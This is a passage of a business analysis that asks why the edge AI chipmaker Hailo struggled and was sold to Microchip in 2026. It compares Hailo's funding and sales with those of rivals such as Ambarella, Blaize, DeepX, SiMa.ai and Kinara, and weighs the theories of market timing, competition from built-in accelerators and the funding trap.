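Peddie emphasizes competition, counting three remaining independent edge AI chip companies and four large chipmakers "circling". Large chipmakers can build an accelerator into an SoC that the device maker has to buy anyway. If this is what hurt Hailo, sales of edge AI chips should have grown, mostly at companies that sell such SoCs.

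The fourth explanation is the "funded growth trap" described in *Two Israeli startups raised half a billion dollars*, an article on CTech, the English-language site of the newspaper Calcalist. While interest rates were very low, investors paid for growth and promise, and valuations rose far above what the businesses were worth. When the companies needed money again, investors would not pay the old price. The article pairs Hailo with StreamElements, an Israeli maker of software for livestreamers that was sold to the gaming company Razer at about the same time. If this explanation is right, startups that had raised less should have done better, and companies outside the chip industry should have run into the same trouble.

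### Whether there was a market

The Californian company Ambarella sells SoCs for security cameras and cars, two of the markets Hailo had aimed at from the start. Its revenue grew by 37% to $390.7 million in the year to January 2026, and 80% of that, or about $313 million, came from chips with its AI accelerator (Ambarella, 2026). Microchip expected about $4 million a quarter in revenue from Hailo, so Ambarella's edge AI sales were roughly 20 times as large. Device makers were therefore buying such chips in volume before Hailo ran out of money.

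But the $313 million overstates the demand for AI. Ambarella's chief executive, Fermi Wang, explained in SecurityInfoWatch's *Edge AI in Security and Robotics Powers Record Revenue for Ambarella* (2025) that the company counts the full price of every chip that contains its accelerator. The chip also cleans up the picture and encodes the video, functions a camera maker has to pay for anyway, so some buyers may hardly use the accelerator.

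Companies that depended more heavily on AI acceleration did much worse. Blaize, another Californian maker of edge AI chips, went public in January 2025 through a SPAC, the route that Hailo later tried to take. In the second quarter of 2026 its revenue rose to $12.0 million from $2.7 million in the first, according to Blaize (2026). But most of the growth came from reselling other companies' servers, and the gross margin, the share of revenue left after paying for the goods, fell from 58% to 8%:

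0.58 × $2.7 million ≈ $1.6 million

0.08 × $12.0 million ≈ $1.0 million

Blaize therefore sold more than four times as much and had less left over. It lost $28.8 million that quarter, almost twice the roughly $15 million Hailo had been losing each quarter before its layoffs. Blaize's revenue fell to about $0.5 million in the third quarter, according to preliminary figures (Blaize, 2026). By then the company had announced that it would cut about 26% of its workforce, which it expected to save around $8 million a year (Blaize, 2026).

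Dinakar Munagala, Blaize's chief executive, blamed expensive memory and "the pace at which opportunity converts into orders". Globes heard much the same complaint about Hailo's market. Munagala's statement deserves more weight than an anonymous remark, because a listed company that misleads investors about its orders risks being sued. But some of Blaize's prospective customers may have bought from someone else, rather than just being slow to order.

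The Korean company DeepX, whose DX-M1 competes directly with the Hailo-8, also had modest sales. By April 2026, about eight months after mass production began, it had received 30 orders worth $6.1 million, according to ZDNet Korea's *딥엑스, 레고형 AI 풀스택 공개…"韓 피지컬 AI 수출국 만들 것* (2026). The orders included a first batch of 30,000 chips for the Chinese internet company Baidu. That is a little over $2 million a quarter, less than Microchip expected from Hailo. DeepX was aiming for about $40 million of revenue in 2026, $25 million of it from products, according to The Korea Herald's *DeepX touts low-power AI chip to challenge Nvidia*, but it set that target while preparing to go public.

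The strongest apparent evidence against the claim that Hailo was too early is the purchase of other edge AI companies. In February 2025 the Dutch chipmaker NXP agreed to buy Kinara, a Californian company that, like Hailo, made separate accelerators for devices. NXP says it completed the purchase that October for $307 million in cash. In 2026 Analog Devices agreed to pay $1.35 billion for Alif, which makes small processors with built-in accelerators.

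Those prices show that large chipmakers expected the market to be valuable. They don't show that Kinara's or Alif's customers were already ordering much, since NXP and Analog Devices sell thousands of other products and can wait years for a new line to pay off. The purchases are therefore compatible with a slow market. Ambarella's revenue is the stronger objection, because it shows that device makers did buy edge AI in those years. But the market for accelerators sold as separate chips, Hailo's main product, remained small.

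### Whether the money went to data centers

The dates fit this explanation poorly. Hailo raised $120 million in April 2024, 17 months after ChatGPT came out, when the rush into data-center chips was already well under way. Its financial crisis came later, while several of its rivals were raising large sums.

SiMa.ai, a Californian startup founded in 2018, is the clearest example because it has stayed with robots, drones and cars. On 28 September 2026, a week after Microchip completed its purchase of Hailo, SiMa.ai announced that it had raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.45 billion, according to Dina (2026), in *SiMa.ai raises $150m at $1.45bn valuation to rival Nvidia at the edge*. Investors had valued it at $960 million in July 2025. If both figures include the new money, the price per share rose by about 35% in 14 months:

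($1,450 million − $150 million) ÷ $960 million ≈ 1.35

New investors took part, including J.P. Morgan and Baron Capital, so the higher price did not come only from existing investors protecting their stakes. But SiMa.ai did not publish its revenue, saying only that its "revenue growth quadrupled" between 2024 and 2025. That could mean that revenue quadrupled or that the growth rate did, for example from 5% to 20%. The round shows that edge AI could still attract money in 2026, but it is weak evidence of how many chips SiMa.ai had sold.

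South Korea allows a direct comparison of the two kinds of chipmaker. Investors valued Rebellions and FuriosaAI, which mainly make data-center chips, at about 3.4 trillion and 3 trillion won (about $2.4 billion and $2.1 billion at the article's exchange rate), according to The Korea Times' *Korean NPU makers seek track records ahead of potential IPOs* (2026). DeepX, whose chips run AI outside the data center, reached a valuation of $2.2 billion in August 2026, four times its previous one, according to Dina's *DeepX hits $2.2bn on chips that run AI outside the data centre* (2026).

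The cash was less evenly divided. Rebellions raised $448 million in its March round, whereas DeepX had signed up only about $29 million by early August, all from existing backers, and was still negotiating for up to $209 million more. A high price in such a small share sale is weak evidence of investor demand, as it was in Hailo's 2024 round. Data-center companies got more of the money in Korea, but edge AI companies still got some.

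Axelera, the Dutch maker of the Metis accelerator, fits the explanation better. It raised $250 million in February 2026, while Hailo was looking for a SPAC, and planned to spend part of it on manufacturing a new chip, Europa, according to Reuters' *European AI chip startup Axelera raises additional $250 million* (2026). Axelera AI (2026) promotes Europa for office servers and data centers as well as devices, and says it is winning customers among Europe's large public AI computing centers. By November it was in talks to raise about $400 million more, according to IO+'s *Axelera AI in talks to raise $400 million more* (2026). Investors may have been paying for Axelera's data-center plans rather than its more than 600 existing customers.

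But a product for servers did not guarantee funding either. The Canadian company Untether AI made accelerator cards for servers and edge devices. It closed in June 2025 after failing to raise money earlier that year, according to Benefits and Pensions Monitor's *Untether AI exits as chip talent shifts to AMD in acquihire move*.

The shift may have hurt Hailo more by drawing away customers' attention than by drawing away investors' money. In Korea, Rebellions is supplying servers on which a model with 30 billion weights will analyze footage from public security cameras to detect fires and suspicious behavior and generate descriptions of them. That model is far too large for a Hailo-10H, which handles models with about 6 billion weights. City authorities that want written descriptions may prefer to keep simple cameras and run the AI in a control center. DeepX has adapted by selling cards that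 analyze several cameras' video in one server on site. So far there are only a handful of these projects, too few to account for Hailo's weak sales since 2019.

A general shortage of money for edge AI therefore can't explain why Hailo failed to raise any in 2026. Investors had reason to treat Hailo differently from DeepX, even though DeepX's orders were no larger. DeepX had been selling its chip in volume for about a year, so an optimist could still expect sales to grow quickly. Hailo had been supplying samples since 2019, and its sales had been disappointing for several years.

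### Accelerators built into other companies' chips

Hailo always had competitors. *Hailo Democratizes Edge Artificial Intelligence Through Power Efficient Edge Computing Box*, an old ABI Research note, described Nvidia, Intel and Qualcomm as active in small computers for edge AI, and Hailo was openly comparing itself with Intel's Movidius chips. Those were mostly separate products, but a built-in accelerator is harder to compete with because of how device makers choose parts.

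Every digital camera needs an SoC anyway. Suppose one without an accelerator costs $15 and a separate accelerator costs $25, for a total of $40. An SoC with a built-in accelerator costs $22. If the camera only needs to find people in 30 pictures a second and the built-in accelerator can do that, the separate chip would add $18 per camera, or $1.8 million for 100,000 cameras, with no useful gain even if it were several times faster. It would also take up space on the circuit board, and the engineers would have to learn a second set of software tools.

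Wang, Ambarella's chief executive, has made this a selling point. In the results for the quarter to April 2026, he stressed that the company's SoCs combine the accelerator, the general processor and the other functions on a single chip (Ambarella, 2026). Ambarella had also supplied camera makers for years before it added AI, so many of them already had software that ran on its chips.

Hailo had an SoC of its own, the Hailo-15, but did not launch it until March 2023. The average price of Ambarella's SoCs rose by about 20% in the year to October 2025, according to SecurityInfoWatch, so customers were willing to pay Ambarella more for better ones.

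Hailo may have lost a design win at one of those customers, Keenfinity, which used to be part of Bosch. Keenfinity chose Ambarella's chips for a motorized security camera that analyzes its own video and for a thermal camera. Hailo had listed Bosch among its customers by 2023, but Bosch is a huge group, and there is no public evidence that its camera business ever tried a Hailo chip. SiMa.ai also names Bosch among its customers and partners, so Bosch's presence on such a list is weak evidence of large orders.

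Competition may have been even harder in China, where Globes says Hailo had many of its customers. Chinese chipmakers such as Rockchip sell inexpensive SoCs with built-in accelerators, which Chinese camera makers can buy without depending on a foreign supplier. The number of orders Hailo lost to them is unknown.

Hailo's surviving rivals are moving towards jobs that need more computing power. SiMa.ai's current chips reach 50 TOPS and its next ones should reach 1,000, according to Business Standard's *Physical AI firm SiMa.ai raises $150 mn in Series C*. Axelera is moving into servers. Built-in accelerators taking over the simpler work could explain this shift, but so could the growing size of AI models.

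However, NXP paid $307 million for Kinara, which makes separate accelerators, even though NXP already built accelerators into its own processors. After the purchase, NXP advertised a range from microcontrollers through larger processors to separate accelerators. A robot maker might start with a processor that has a small built-in accelerator and add a Kinara chip when it needs more speed, buying both from NXP. So there is still a market for separate accelerators, but they are harder to sell for a company that can't offer such a range.

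Danon's comment on the sale fits this. Microchip quoted Danon, Hailo's chief executive, as saying that Microchip's "customer reach, channel scale and broad technology portfolio" would bring the chips to more customers. Executives usually praise the buyer in such announcements, but Danon expected the sale to give Hailo better access to customers, which would have helped little if the market for its chips didn't exist yet.

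### The funding trap

A high valuation becomes a problem only when a company needs to raise more money. If Hailo had needed $100 million in 2025, it would have had to give up about 8% of its shares at a valuation of $1.2 billion before the new money, or 25% at $300 million. Earlier investors often have the right to extra shares if the company later sells shares at a lower price, which leaves founders and employees with even less. Owners therefore have reason to put off raising money at a lower valuation and hope that sales improve, while the company's cash runs down.

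The same reluctance can block a sale. Kinara had raised only $54 million before NXP bought it for $307 million, according to Data Center Dynamics. If Kinara's investors had the right to get their $54 million back first, $253 million was left to share out. If NXP had offered Hailo the same price, and Hailo's investors had the same right to all of the $340 million it had raised, the founders and engineers would have received nothing. The price would also have been only about a quarter of the valuation Hailo had announced ten months earlier. Nobody has reported such an offer, but the strongest support for CTech's account is that Hailo would have looked like a failure at a price that made Kinara a success.

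| Company | Funding | Outcome | Reported sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hailo | $340 million | Bought by Microchip, September 2026, probably for $20–50 million | About $4 million expected for one quarter |
| Kinara | $54 million | Bought by NXP, October 2025, for $307 million | Not published |
| Untether AI | $168 million | Closed in June 2025; AMD took over the team | Not published |
| Blaize | Listed since January 2025 | Cutting about 26% of its workforce | $0.5 million in the third quarter of 2026 |
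| Axelera | Over $450 million | In talks for about $400 million more, November 2026 | Not published |
| SiMa.ai | $500 million | Valued at $1.45 billion, September 2026 | Not published |
| DeepX | First $29 million of a new round | Valued at $2.2 billion, August 2026 | Orders of $6.1 million by April 2026 |
| Ambarella | Listed since 2012 | Still losing money, but growing | $313 million from edge AI in a year |

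Untether failed despite raising less money than Hailo. Raising less limits investors' losses, but a chip startup still needs customers. Untether was founded in 2017, the same year as Hailo, and had raised $168 million, according to Decoder.ca's *Untether AI Shuts Down, Team Acquired by AMD* (2025). Its customers fared worse than Hailo's. Hemmadi's *Toronto chipmaker Untether AI shuts down, sells team to AMD* (2025) reports that the company stopped supplying and supporting its products when AMD took on its engineers.

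StreamElements is useful to CTech's argument because it had no chip development or foundry costs. Slow adoption of edge AI can't have caused its troubles, so the two companies' similar endings suggest a common cause in how investors financed them. But CTech chose the pair because both sold cheaply at about the same time. To show that boom-time valuations lead to cheap sales, it would also have to count the startups that raised money at high valuations in 2021 and did well afterwards. StreamElements also had a problem of its own, since advertisers cut their budgets after the pandemic.

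Low interest rates don't explain all of Hailo's funding either. At the time of the 2024 round, the US central bank's main interest rate was above 5%. Investors had seen two and a half more years of Hailo's sales by then, and they misjudged the company itself when they still valued it at $1.2 billion.

CTech's account also overlaps with the others, since it lists long sales cycles, thin margins and slow adoption among Hailo's difficulties. These kept revenue low, and the trap explains why low revenue led to such a large loss. DeepX and SiMa.ai now have higher valuations than Hailo ever did, but one has small orders and the other hasn't published its revenue. They could end up in Hailo's position if their sales don't grow before they next need money.

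### What the insiders left out

Globes' unnamed sources knew Hailo's affairs well, and people who know a private company that well are often its employees, investors or advisers. "Ahead of its time" is a convenient explanation for all of them. An investor who backed the right idea too early can still raise another fund, and a manager can still found another company. Neither gains anything by saying that Hailo chose the wrong product, entered too many markets or hired too many people. The sources may still be right about the timing, but their agreement adds little evidence.

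Some evidence does point to the product. The Hailo-8 was fast, but it could not run every common network, and in some tests it lost more accuracy than DeepX's chip. It may also have been expensive to make. DeepX's chief executive, Kim Lok-won, told reporters that the company's chip was about a quarter the size of competing ones, which lowers manufacturing cost. ZDNet Korea does not name the competitors, and Kim was promoting a product, but the Hailo-8's built-in memory does take up a lot of silicon. However, that memory also saves device makers from buying a separate memory chip, a saving that grew in 2026 as memory prices rose.

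Hailo sold more than 500,000 processors, and at the time of the sale it had more than 100 active customers and a community of over 10,000 developers, according to CTech. Many chip startups never get that far. Hailo's record rules out the harshest explanation, that it had no working product, and counts against the idea that nobody wanted one yet. But the developer community was less of an advantage than it seemed. DeepX also lists Raspberry Pi as a partner, so a hobbyist who starts with a Hailo board can easily switch to a rival's.

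Orders from those customers were small. If Hailo's sales stayed at $4 million a quarter and 100 customers shared them equally, each would spend $160,000 a year, though real orders were surely less equal. At an assumed $50 per chip, $160,000 buys 3,200 chips, enough for a specialized industrial machine but not for a popular camera. If these small orders grew every year, that would suggest Hailo was early to the market. If customers ordered once and then disappeared, they probably found something better or cheaper.

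Hailo's sales staff presumably know what device makers did after each unsuccessful trial, and that information would distinguish between the explanations better than any public figure. If most of them postponed their AI products, the market was late. If they bought an SoC from Ambarella or Rockchip, the market existed and Hailo lost it to built-in accelerators. If they ordered chips from DeepX or Kinara, the problem was probably Hailo's own product or its price. The board's papers from 2024 and 2025 would show whether the company turned down a purchase offer or a funding round at a lower valuation, as the funding-trap explanation predicts.

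Several of these explanations probably apply. A camera maker that needs only simple detection can use a built-in accelerator today, while a robot maker that needs much more may not order in volume for years. Hailo would have lost the first customer and had to wait for the second. Its large funding and high valuation are consistent with either problem and would have made both worse. The explanations conflict only over the customers who turned Hailo down, because a device maker that bought a rival's chip was not waiting for the market to develop.
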